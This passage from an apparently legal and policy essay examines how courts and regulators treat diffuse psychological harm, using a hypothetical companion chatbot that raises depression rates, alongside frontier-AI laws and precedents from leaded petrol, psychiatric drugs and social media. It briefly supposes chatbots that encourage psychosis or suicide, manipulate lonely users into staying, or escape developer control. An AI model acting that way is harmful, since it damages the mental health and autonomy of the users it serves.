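For product A this is (2.1 − 2.0) ÷ 2.1, or about 4.8%. Of the 210,000 users who became depressed, 10,000 would have stayed well without the feature, but each of the 210,000 can show only a one-in-21 chance of being among them. If they all sued separately with no further evidence, they would all lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 10,000 illnesses even if it admitted that its feature had caused them.

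The probability passes 50% only when the feature more than doubles the rate. A federal appeals court applied this standard in 1995 to claims that a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, and the Texas Supreme Court adopted a similar one two years later. Other courts treat a doubled risk as helpful but not essential. The table applies the doubling requirement to product A's 10 million users.

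| Depression rate with the feature | Extra episodes | Share due to the feature | Who recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 10,000 | 4.8% | Nobody |
| 3.0% | 100,000 | 33% | Nobody |
| 3.9% | 190,000 | 49% | Nobody |
| 4.1% | 210,000 | 51% | All 410,000 depressed users |

A company could cause 190,000 depressive episodes and owe nothing, when it should owe damages for all of them. If it caused 20,000 more, it would owe damages to everyone who became depressed. That is about twice what it should owe, because about half of those people would have become depressed anyway.

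The 4.8% is also a minimum, because the 10,000 extra episodes are a net figure. If the feature caused 30,000 episodes and prevented 20,000, it would be responsible for 30,000 of the 210,000, or 14%. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have long warned courts against mistaking the net effect, which is all a comparison of rates can show, for the total number of cases caused. A plaintiff suing over product A would still fall well short of 50%, and would have no easy way to prove the higher figure.

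Plaintiffs can have a stronger case if the harm is concentrated. Suppose all 10,000 extra episodes occur among the heaviest 2% of users, or 200,000 people. At the ordinary rate, 4,000 of them would have become depressed anyway, so the feature would account for 10,000 of their 14,000 episodes, or 71%, and each of them could meet the standard. Heavy users are probably lonelier to begin with, but even if their ordinary rate were 4%, the feature's share would be 56%. The company could therefore be liable to thousands of people or to no one for the same 10,000 episodes, depending on whether anyone has studied heavy users separately, which requires usage data that the company holds.

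The same arithmetic applies to physical illness, but some physical diseases indicate their cause in a way that depression does not. Mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the lungs, is so closely linked to asbestos that a diagnosis is strong evidence that asbestos caused it.

### Market-share and proportional liability

Courts have sometimes relaxed the causation rules when applying them strictly would let a careless company avoid all liability. The best-known American example is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The plaintiffs were women who had developed cancer after their mothers took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and they could not tell which of many manufacturers had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them recover from each company according to its share of the market.

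In *Sindell*, market-share liability dealt with uncertainty about which company had sold the drug DES. Product A's users have a different problem, because they know which company supplied the feature but don't know whether it made them ill. The rule would also be hard to apply to someone who used several companion apps before becoming depressed. It worked for DES because the manufacturers sold essentially the same drug, but companion apps differ in how they behave.

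Proportional liability fits product A better. Under this rule, a company pays each ill user in proportion to the probability that its product caused the illness, rather than paying in full above 50% and nothing below. The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed a version of this for mass-exposure cases in 1984. If each episode is valued at $20,000, as in the previous section, every depressed user of product A would receive 4.8% of that, or about $952. Payments to 210,000 people would total $200 million, which equals the loss the feature caused. The company would have good reason to spend $50 million on the redesign that prevents that loss.

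Proportional liability has loose precedents. Many American states let patients recover damages for a lost chance of survival when a doctor's mistake reduced odds that were already below 50%. In 2006 Britain's highest court held that employers who had exposed a worker to asbestos should each pay only in proportion to the risk they had created. Parliament reversed the result for mesothelioma within months, because victims were not fully compensated when some of their employers had gone out of business. The reversal reflects the main objection to proportional liability, that it compensates people badly. The 10,000 users whom product A harmed would receive less than $10 million between them, while the other $190 million would go to people who would have become depressed anyway.

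It would also be expensive to run. Litigating a $952 claim costs far more than the claim is worth, so few users would bring one. A class action or a single payment to a public fund would avoid this. Both would work mainly as deterrents, with the money going to mental-health services, for example, rather than to identified victims. Such an arrangement looks more like a tax on harmful features than a tort claim, and a legislature may be better placed than a court to set it up.

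The payment would depend on a very small difference between two rates, which even the trial described earlier, with 315,000 people in each group, would estimate with considerable uncertainty. If the trial found an increase of 0.10 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.17, or 3,000 to 17,000 extra episodes and a bill of $60 million to $340 million. The company could reasonably object to paying the higher figure on that evidence, but even the lower figure exceeds the cost of the redesign.

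## How statutes define the harm that regulators may act on

A regulator can restrict a product without proving that it made any particular person ill, so regulation looks better suited than lawsuits to a feature like product A. But a regulator has only the powers a statute gives it. If the statute's definition of harm leaves out depression or dependence, the regulator can't act on them, however many people they affect. An American case from the early 1980s about restarting a nuclear reactor shows how much can depend on the definition.

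### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. No dangerous radiation escaped, but many residents left their homes for several days. A presidential commission concluded that the accident's main health effect was on the mental health of residents and workers. The other reactor was already shut down for refuelling, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered its owner, Metropolitan Edison, to keep it shut until the agency had decided whether it was safe to run.

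People Against Nuclear Energy, a group made up mostly of neighbours, argued that a restart would cause severe psychological distress. It described intense anxiety with skin rashes and aggravated ulcers. The NRC's own licensing board recommended considering the distress, but the commissioners split two to two in December 1980, which kept the issue out of the hearing. Commissioner Hendrie reasoned that Congress had chosen nuclear power "even if it makes some people uneasy." Commissioner Bradford voted to hear the evidence because no other agency had the authority to act on it.

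The group sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. It won in the D.C. Circuit in *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982). The court reasoned that effects on psychological health are effects on health. The NRC had objected that distress is hard to quantify, and the court answered that the Act requires agencies to find ways of weighing what they can't yet measure. The court ordered the NRC only to study whether the effects were significant enough to require a new environmental impact statement, and the NRC could still have approved the restart afterwards. The court also held that the Atomic Energy Act, which governs reactor safety, did not require the agency to consider the distress.

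In 1983, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision on the environmental statute. Justice Rehnquist and all the parties accepted that health can include psychological health. But he held that the Act covers only effects with a reasonably close causal connection to a change in the physical environment, a requirement he compared to proximate cause in tort law. The NRC had studied the warm water, fog and low-level radiation that the restart would release. Rehnquist reasoned that the residents' distress came instead from the perceived risk of another accident, and that "a risk of an accident is not an effect on the physical environment."

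Rehnquist gave practical reasons too. Agencies would need psychiatric expertise irrelevant to their other work, and paying for it would leave less for protecting the environment. They would also struggle to distinguish people a project had made ill from people who merely opposed it. The Court had a similar worry about fake or trivial claims in *Gottshall* eleven years later.

The decision is narrower than it first appears, because it required the cause of the harm to be physical but allowed the harm itself to be mental. Rehnquist rejected the appeals court's view that the severity of the residents' distress mattered, writing that "the gravity of harm does not change its character." He applied the same reasoning to bodily harm. If strict federal rules forced hospitals to close and patients died as a result, their deaths would not be environmental effects either. Justice Brennan added in a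 concurring opinion that psychological injuries count when they result from the direct sensory impact of a change in the environment, which would presumably include constant noise.

Even so, the NRC could ignore distress that residents said they were already suffering, while it studied the consequences of accidents that might never happen.

The Court's reasoning about risk would not apply to most chatbot users, because it concerned illness caused by fear of a future event. When a man becomes psychotic after eight months of conversations with a chatbot, the product itself has affected him, much as noise affects a neighbour. But the case still shows that a serious illness can fall outside an agency's duties because of the statute's subject, even when everyone accepts that the illness is real. The Court left it to Congress to provide "a more explicit statutory instruction" if it wanted agencies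 to consider such harm.

### American product safety and consumer protection

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the American agency most obviously concerned with dangerous products, and it can set standards, ban products and order recalls. The *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) defines the "risk of injury" the agency may act on as "a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness." Depression is an illness, and the definition does not contain the word "physical". The words "or frequent" also suggest that an illness can count if it is common but not grave, which helps bring diffuse harms within the definition.

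The larger obstacle is the kind of product the Act covers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, the definition of "consumer product" largely determines what the CPSC may regulate. The Act defines it as "any article, or component part thereof", and excludes several categories that other agencies handle, such as medicines. A doll with a chatbot inside is plainly an article, but a companion app downloaded to a phone may not be, since the drafters in 1972 had physical goods in mind. The CPSC staff report *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021) similarly found no statute authorising the agency to regulate AI specifically, but concluded that its authority covers consumer products with AI built into them.

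In January 2026, three senators urged the Consumer Product Safety Commission to protect children from AI toys, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*. Retail Consumer Products Law's *Playtime with AI* (2026) reports that their concerns included toys that "inhibit creativity" or disrupt how children learn about healthy relationships. Toys are consumer products, but the agency's present statute covers risks of death, injury and illness, so it would have difficulty acting on the concern about creativity.

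The duty to report dangers is also somewhat narrower than the power to act on them. Under *15 USC 2064*, a company must immediately tell the CPSC about a product that creates "an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death", a phrase that omits illness. It must also report defects that could create a substantial hazard, and in judging the hazard the agency can consider how many defective products the company has sold. A company whose companion doll caused depression might have to report it under this second requirement, but only if the doll's warmth counts as a defect.

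The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices, including those that involve software. It may stop a practice that causes "substantial injury" to consumers if they cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. Congress didn't define substantial injury, but the FTC accepted in a 1980 policy statement that it can include "a small harm to a large number of people", which closely matches diffuse harm. In the same statement, however, the FTC wrote that "emotional impact and other more subjective types of harm" will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. It was therefore much less willing to add up distress across a population than small losses of money. Diagnosed depression is arguably not subjective in this sense, but the FTC would still have to show that the product causes it.

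The FTC can also demand information without first showing any injury. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. These orders were a mild precaution compared with a ban, but the FTC issued them before anyone had established how common the harm was.

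### Laws on frontier AI

California and New York have passed laws specifically about the most powerful AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework for "catastrophic risk". It defines this as the risk that a model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of three things: help someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escape the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft.

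New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set its threshold at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that threshold with California's definition, including the same three kinds of incident. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

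The table applies these definitions to product A, the companion feature that causes 10,000 depressive episodes, and product B, whose fault kills 50 users.

| Law | Harm it covers | Other conditions | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Act | Death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness | Must be an "article" | Probably, if part of a physical product | Yes, if a physical product |
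| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage | Single incident of a listed kind | No | No |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | 100 or more deaths, or $1 billion in damages | Listed kinds of conduct | No | No |
| RAISE Act, final version | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | No | No |

Product B falls one death short of California's threshold. Even with 51 deaths it would not qualify, because the deaths would occur in separate incidents and the law's list does not include ordinary faults. The laws on frontier AI therefore treat products A and B the same way. They cover sudden catastrophes and leave out all other harm, whether bodily or mental.

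Product A is excluded because its harm doesn't come from a single incident and it does nothing on the list. It may have enough victims, since the feature causes 200 times as many serious injuries as the threshold if a depressive episode counts as one. It might well count, because the drafters wrote "serious injury" here and "bodily injury" or "serious physical injury" elsewhere, and courts usually assume that a legislature changes its wording to change the meaning. A chatbot that encouraged 51 people to kill themselves would probably fall outside the list as well, because California treats aiding a suicide as a separate crime from murder. Product A doesn't meet the financial threshold either. At $20,000 an episode, it costs its users $200 million, but even a loss five times as large wouldn't qualify, because it would be a loss of health and the threshold covers only property.

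The reporting rules treat physical and psychological harm differently. A developer must report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes "death or bodily injury", with no minimum number of victims. Taken literally, this covers a loss of control that breaks one person's wrist but not one that drives a person into psychosis, unless the psychosis leads to physical injury or the event qualifies as an incident in some other way. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, but only 24 hours in either state when there is an imminent risk of "death or serious physical injury".

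These definitions also affect companies' own policies. Both laws require a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk, so a framework that never mentions depression or dependence can comply. The state thresholds are lower than the one in OpenAI's framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

The federal government's arrangement for early access to AI models is narrower still. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to create a classified process for measuring "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to decide how capable a model must be to qualify for early access. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days with a qualifying model before they release it to other trusted partners. Agencies cannot use this section of the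 order to create a licensing requirement.

A White House official said the framework was complete by its August deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In November the administration declined to give key documents about it to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore can't check the tests. But the order mentions only hacking ability, so a model could pass every test it calls for and still make users psychotic or give them fatal medical advice. Like the state laws, the order singles out threats to security and leaves out other bodily harm and mental harm.

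### European laws that name mental harm

European lawmakers have been much more willing to include mental health in their definitions. Five texts include it or come close to doing so, but each limits which mental harms count.

| Text | Wording or qualifier | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive (2024) | "Medically recognised damage to psychological health" | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
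| General Product Safety Regulation | Consumers' "health and safety"; the preamble mentions depression and loss of sleep | 13 December 2024 |
| Digital Services Act | "Serious negative consequences" for physical and mental well-being | August 2023 for the first very large platforms |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | "Significant harm"; the preamble mentions psychological health | 2 February 2025 |
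| Code of practice for general-purpose AI | "Strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" | Published July 2025 |

The Product Liability Directive is a compensation law, which courts rather than regulators apply. It covers software and makes companies liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. The man who spent six weeks in hospital with psychosis would have a medically recognised injury, so he would not need to show that he was in physical danger, which many American states would require. Emotional dependence is less likely to qualify as an injury. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which the directive's preamble mentions as a guide, includes gambling and gaming disorders but has no diagnosis for dependence on a chatbot.

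Under the directive, if a product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage unless the company shows otherwise. Product A's maker could probably rebut this presumption by pointing out that about 95% of its depressed users would have become depressed anyway. The presumption would help a user with psychosis and a transcript full of encouragement much more.

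The General Product Safety Regulation comes closest to treating mental and physical harm equally. It defines a product as safe only if it poses no more than minimal, acceptable risks over its actual duration of use, and a risk can be serious even if its effects are not immediate. The preamble quotes the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being, and warns that new technologies may cause depression, loss of sleep and developmental problems in children. Preambles guide interpretation but do not themselves create duties. The regulation also applies to any "item", a word that fits a standalone app as awkwardly as "article" does in the American statute.

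The most relevant enforcement has come under the Digital Services Act. The Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including serious effects on mental well-being. They must do so every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. In April 2024, TikTok launched a scheme in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos. TikTok had not first assessed whether the scheme might be addictive, so within weeks the European Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend it. TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU, and the Commission made the withdrawal binding in August.

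This case is strong evidence that regulators sometimes act on diffuse mental harm. The Commission acted in under four months against a feature whose danger was compulsive use, without showing that anyone had become ill. It could move quickly because the alleged breach was a missing assessment, which is easy to establish. In February 2026, the Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok's main app breached the Act through addictive features such as infinite scrolling.

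Chatbots fit the Digital Services Act less easily. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU over six months in 2025, well above the threshold for a very large search engine. Product A has 10 million users in total, so these duties would not apply to it even if a companion app counted as a platform. A company could therefore cause 10,000 additional depressive episodes while being too small for a mandatory risk assessment.

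The AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. Under the preamble, harm may accumulate over time and the provider need not intend it, which makes the bans easier to apply to chatbots. But the ban on manipulation applies only if the technique impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Ordinary warmth and agreement, like product A's, would be hard to fit into that description, though a companion that begged lonely users not to log off would fit better. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but no regulator appears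 to have fined a chatbot company under these bans as of early December 2026.

The code of practice tells developers of the most capable general-purpose models how to meet their duties under the same Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The definition of harmful manipulation covers "strategic distortion" aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, so the drafters seem to have had propaganda and fraud in mind. An agreeable AI companion that slowly isolates its users does so without a strategy, but signatories must also look for other risks to public health that can spread at scale. The Commission could reasonably argue that a feature causing thousands of depressive episodes is such a risk.

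The code differs most clearly from California law in its rules on incidents. Under the code, companies report serious harm to a person's mental or physical health within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. A company might therefore have to report one user's psychosis, but it would still have nothing to report about Product A, because no one could link the feature to any particular user's depression.

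When a safety statute is new or hard to apply, a regulator may use a different law. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined the developer €5 million. The authority was partly concerned about mental health, but the breaches it found were of privacy law, including the lack of effective age checks. A data protection authority can stop a product for such breaches but may have no power to require a less harmful design.

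### Companion chatbots: suicide and dependence

The laws on companion chatbots are the most direct evidence that lawmakers do not neglect all psychological harms from AI, because they wrote these laws to address such harms without waiting for proof of causation. New York's law and California's SB 243 are both mainly about suicide. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026, while the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths were still at an early stage.

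New York requires anyone who offers an AI companion to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The provider must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California bars companies from operating a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and requires them to publish the protocol. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever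 is greater. This right to sue avoids some difficulties of proving negligence, but only for breaches of these duties.

Neither state requires a company to find out whether users are becoming dependent or depressed. The three-hour reminders come closest, but they would reach few people, since even the heaviest user in the MIT trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Earlier versions of California's SB 243 addressed dependence. They would have required companies to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed that provision before the bill passed and kept the suicide protocol.

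That choice is better evidence for unequal treatment than the general wording of older statutes, because the same legislators had both harms in front of them. But it may have an innocent explanation, since a company can recognise an explicit statement about suicide and knows how to respond, whereas nobody has agreed on how much attachment is too much. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found more attachment but no measurable harm to emotional health, so a legislator could reasonably have hesitated to act on attachment.

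China has gone further. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on humanlike AI services in December 2025, and final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly mentioned suicide. It also barred providers from designing services to replace users' social lives or induce dependence. It required them to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, intervene in cases of addiction, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and let users leave a companion without obstruction.

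These duties have drawbacks. To judge how dependent users are, a company has to monitor their feelings, monitoring that the Microsoft detectors were built to avoid. Users in a country with extensive censorship have particular reason to worry about who sees the results. Because there is no accepted measure of dependence, a company might also interrupt many people who are merely fond of a companion.

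The draft also required a security assessment when a provider launched a humanlike service, and again when the service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Product A, with 10 million users, would be well past both thresholds. An assessor could check whether its maker tracked dependence and offered breaks, but would not detect the extra depression, because the draft did not require a comparison with people who lack the feature.

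## How regulators handled mental and cognitive harm from lead, medicines and social media

Regulators have sometimes acted on mental or cognitive harm even when no doctor could have traced it to its cause in an individual patient. American officials cut the lead in petrol partly because it was lowering children's IQs by a few points each, and they kept a diet drug off the market because it made some people depressed. Regulators took far longer to act on social media, whose makers never had to test it on anyone before launch.

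### Leaded petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1922 because it was a cheap way to stop engines knocking. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) describes the first warning, which came within a few years, when a group of workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, developed acute neuropsychiatric illness. Of these workers, 80% had convulsions and five died. Production stopped briefly, then resumed. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General examined about 250 drivers and garage workers, and in 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban. It added that longer use might cause slower damage and asked for more research, most of which the government then left to the industry.

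The committee had looked for poisoning that a doctor could recognise in one person, and doctors kept doing so for decades. Children usually show symptoms such as abdominal pain and clumsiness once their blood contains at least 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre (µg/dl). *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control still used 60 as its threshold for concern in the 1970s. A child who had lost four IQ points at half that level had no symptoms, and nobody could know what the child would otherwise have scored. Similarly, nobody can know whether a depressed user of Product A would have been depressed without it.

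Blood tests solved the first part of the problem by measuring exposure. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that American screening programmes between 1972 and 1975 found blood lead above 40 µg/dl in 11% of the children they tested. A national health survey from 1976 to 1980 found levels above 10 µg/dl in nearly 80% of young children. In 1983, government researchers published the survey's trend: average blood lead had fallen by 37% in four years, closely following the amount of lead that refiners put in petrol. Because the government ran the survey, no oil company could decide what it measured or whether the results were published.

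The second part was to connect exposure with intelligence. In 1979, the paediatrician Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in milk teeth that Massachusetts schoolchildren had shed, since teeth store lead for years while blood mostly reflects recent exposure. The 58 children with the most lead scored about 4.5 IQ points lower than the 100 with the least, and none of these children had ever had obvious lead poisoning. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* credits this study with the first convincing evidence of lost IQ at fairly low exposure.

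Critics objected that poor children might have more lead in their bodies and, for unrelated reasons, lower IQ scores. Cohort studies largely answered this objection. They tested children's blood for lead from infancy, followed them for years, and adjusted their later IQ scores for the mother's intelligence and the home environment. In 2005, researchers pooled seven such cohorts, with 1,333 children in total, and found that a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 µg/dl was associated with a loss of about 3.9 IQ points.

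The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973, six years before Needleman's study. Angrand and colleagues attribute its action in the 1970s to evidence that exhaust fumes were poisoning children and to the discovery that lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits. A lead manufacturer sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court narrowly ruled for the EPA. The ruling, one of the clearest American decisions in support of precaution, held that the EPA could act on fuels that "will endanger" health without proof that they had already caused harm.

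In March 1985, EPA (1985) announced the largest cut, requiring refiners to reduce lead in gasoline from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.10 by the following January. In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, EPA economists Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) had already estimated that the rule would keep about 172,000 children's blood lead below 25 µg/dl in 1986. They valued this at roughly $900 per child in medical care and $2,600 in remedial teaching, or about $600 million in total. They also estimated how many IQ points children would gain, but did not assign a monetary value to the points themselves.

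Refining costs were expected to rise by $608 million that year, slightly more than the estimated benefits to children. Savings on car maintenance, such as longer-lasting exhaust systems and spark plugs, added another $914 million, which put the rule's benefits well above its costs. The economists also estimated $5.9 billion in benefits from lower blood pressure in men, but the EPA decided not to rely on that figure because the studies were too new. The official case for the rule therefore depended more on savings in car maintenance than on protecting children's minds. Restricting a companion chatbot that makes people depressed would bring no comparable savings, so a regulator would have to justify the restriction by its effects on health alone.

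Quantifying the harm from lead in petrol led to a stricter rule. When the EPA later reviewed 15 of its cost-benefit analyses, it found that the largest gain, $6.7 billion, came from the recommendation to tighten the lead limits.

Economists have since put a value on intelligence itself. *Impact of in utero airborne lead exposure on long-run adult socio-economic outcomes* describes the usual method, which first estimates how lead affects IQ and then how IQ affects earnings:

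benefit = number of children × IQ points gained per child × lifetime earnings per IQ point

The EPA estimated that its 2008 limit on lead in the air would produce a gain of about 400,000 IQ points across the population. If each point adds, say, $10,000 to lifetime earnings, the gain is worth $4 billion. Valuing IQ by earnings leaves out everything else people use their minds for, but it lets regulators add up small losses. Holtcamp (2012), in *Brain Tax*, notes that researchers often call such losses "clinically insignificant", a phrase that describes only the effect on an individual child.

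The delay did a lot of harm. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate that leaded petrol lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or around 2.6 points each. A loss of that size is too small to notice in one person, but if everyone lost 2.6 points, the share of people with an IQ below 70 would rise from about 2.3% to 3.4%, an increase of almost half. Other countries took even longer to act, and Algeria became the last to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021.

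### Medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts from a much stronger position than the EPA did. A company can't sell a new drug until it has tested the drug in trials, usually against a placebo, and given the FDA the results. After approval, the company must also send the FDA reports of serious side effects.

Rimonabant, an obesity drug developed by the French company Sanofi-Aventis, shows how drug regulators can respond to psychiatric harm. In trials, people lost nearly five kilograms more over a year with it than with a placebo, and European regulators approved it in June 2006. FDA staff pooled the company's trials and found psychiatric side effects in 26% of people on the full dose, against 14% on placebo. The odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were about 1.9 times as high with the drug. In June 2007, the FDA's outside advisers voted 14–0 against approval, and the company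 withdrew its application the same month.

European regulators suspended sales of rimonabant in October 2008, after concluding that it roughly doubled the risk of psychiatric disorders. A trial of 18,695 patients, stopped early because of the suspension, later confirmed the danger. Serious psychiatric side effects occurred in 2.5% of patients on rimonabant and 1.3% on placebo. There were four suicides on the drug and one on placebo, too few to draw a conclusion. The trial also found no reduction in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, so American patients seem to have missed little benefit other than weight loss.

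Rimonabant is the best counterexample to the idea that regulators take mental harm less seriously. The FDA's advisers rejected the drug mostly because of depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts, and nobody had to identify a particular patient it had made ill. But its effect was also large. It increased the rate of serious psychiatric side effects by 1.2 percentage points, which is 12 times the increase in depression that product A causes. Product A would probably have passed the same trials.

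The FDA took much longer with antidepressants. In 1990, psychiatrists described six patients who had become intensely preoccupied with suicide after starting fluoxetine (Prozac). Depressed people are already at risk of suicide, and in 1991 the agency's advisers found no credible evidence that the drug was responsible. Better evidence came as a by-product of a 1997 law that gave companies six more months without generic competition if they tested their drugs in children. In 2003, results for the antidepressant paroxetine suggested a risk, and British regulators told doctors not to prescribe it to depressed patients under 18.

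The FDA then pooled data from 24 antidepressant trials involving about 4,400 children and teenagers. Experts at Columbia University reclassified the possible suicidal events for the agency without knowing which patients had taken the drug. About 4% of patients on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo. No patients died by suicide. In October 2004, the agency ordered a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label.

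No single trial could have settled the question. The trials averaged fewer than 200 patients, so a typical one would have had about four cases on the drug and two on placebo, a difference that often arises by chance. Pooling the trials worked because each had a placebo group and the FDA could demand the records. Chatbot researchers might also pool their trials, but they would first have to measure the same outcomes, and few chatbot trials so far have counted diagnosed illness.

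The antidepressant warnings may themselves have caused harm. Lu and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2014) studied records from 11 American health plans and found that antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% lower in the second year after the warnings than earlier trends predicted. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they used as a measure of suicide attempts, were about 22% higher than predicted. Suicides did not change measurably.

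Critics replied that this kind of poisoning is a poor measure of suicide attempts, because it misses most of them and includes some accidents. They also said that other national data showed no similar rise. An earlier study had linked falling prescriptions to a rise in youth suicide in 2004, but most of the fall in prescriptions came after that year. In 2024, a systematic review of the 11 studies with the strongest designs concluded that the warnings had reduced diagnosis and treatment, and that poisonings and suicides had risen after them. Stephen Soumerai, who led the review, had also worked on the disputed 2014 study.

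The fall in treatment is well established, and some of the patients who went untreated must have needed treatment. It is much less certain that anyone died as a result. The FDA's label was one of the milder steps available and left the drugs on sale, but it changed the care of many teenagers who had never had a suicidal reaction.

Varenicline, a drug for quitting smoking, is a clearer case of a false alarm. The FDA approved it in 2006 and soon received reports of hostility, depression and suicide. By 2009 it had counted 98 suicides and 188 attempts and added a boxed warning. But smokers have higher suicide rates than other people, and quitting nicotine can itself cause irritability and low mood. No one could tell from the reports how many of these people would have become ill without the drug.

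The FDA therefore required the manufacturer, Pfizer, to run a trial large enough to find out. Researchers randomly assigned 8,144 smokers, half of them with a history of psychiatric illness, to varenicline, bupropion, nicotine patches or a placebo. Among smokers without such a history, 1.3% had a serious psychiatric reaction on varenicline and 2.4% on placebo. Among smokers with a psychiatric history, the rates were 6.5% and 4.9%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Varenicline was also the most effective treatment for helping smokers quit. The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016, more than seven years after adding it, and in the meantime some smokers had presumably avoided the most effective drug.

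The 98 suicides would have looked damning in a newspaper, as accounts of chatbot psychosis do now. But the trial that cleared varenicline also had limits. In smokers with a psychiatric history, the confidence interval for the added risk ran from −0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, so the trial couldn't rule out an effect many times the size of product A's.

### Social media

Facebook opened in 2004 and Instagram in 2010. No law required either to run a trial, keep a comparison group or report illness among users. By the time officials became worried, nearly every American teenager was using social media. Researchers began warning of harm in the 2010s, as depression among teenagers rose. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research in which some teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Two years later, the US Surgeon General warned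 that there was not enough evidence to conclude social media was safe for children.

Scientists still disagree about how much of the rise in depression social media caused. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that their use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. This statistic is a poor guide to the total burden, though it is often taken to mean that the harm is negligible. If half of product A's users had the companion feature, the feature would explain about 0.001% of the variation in who became depressed but would still make thousands of people ill.

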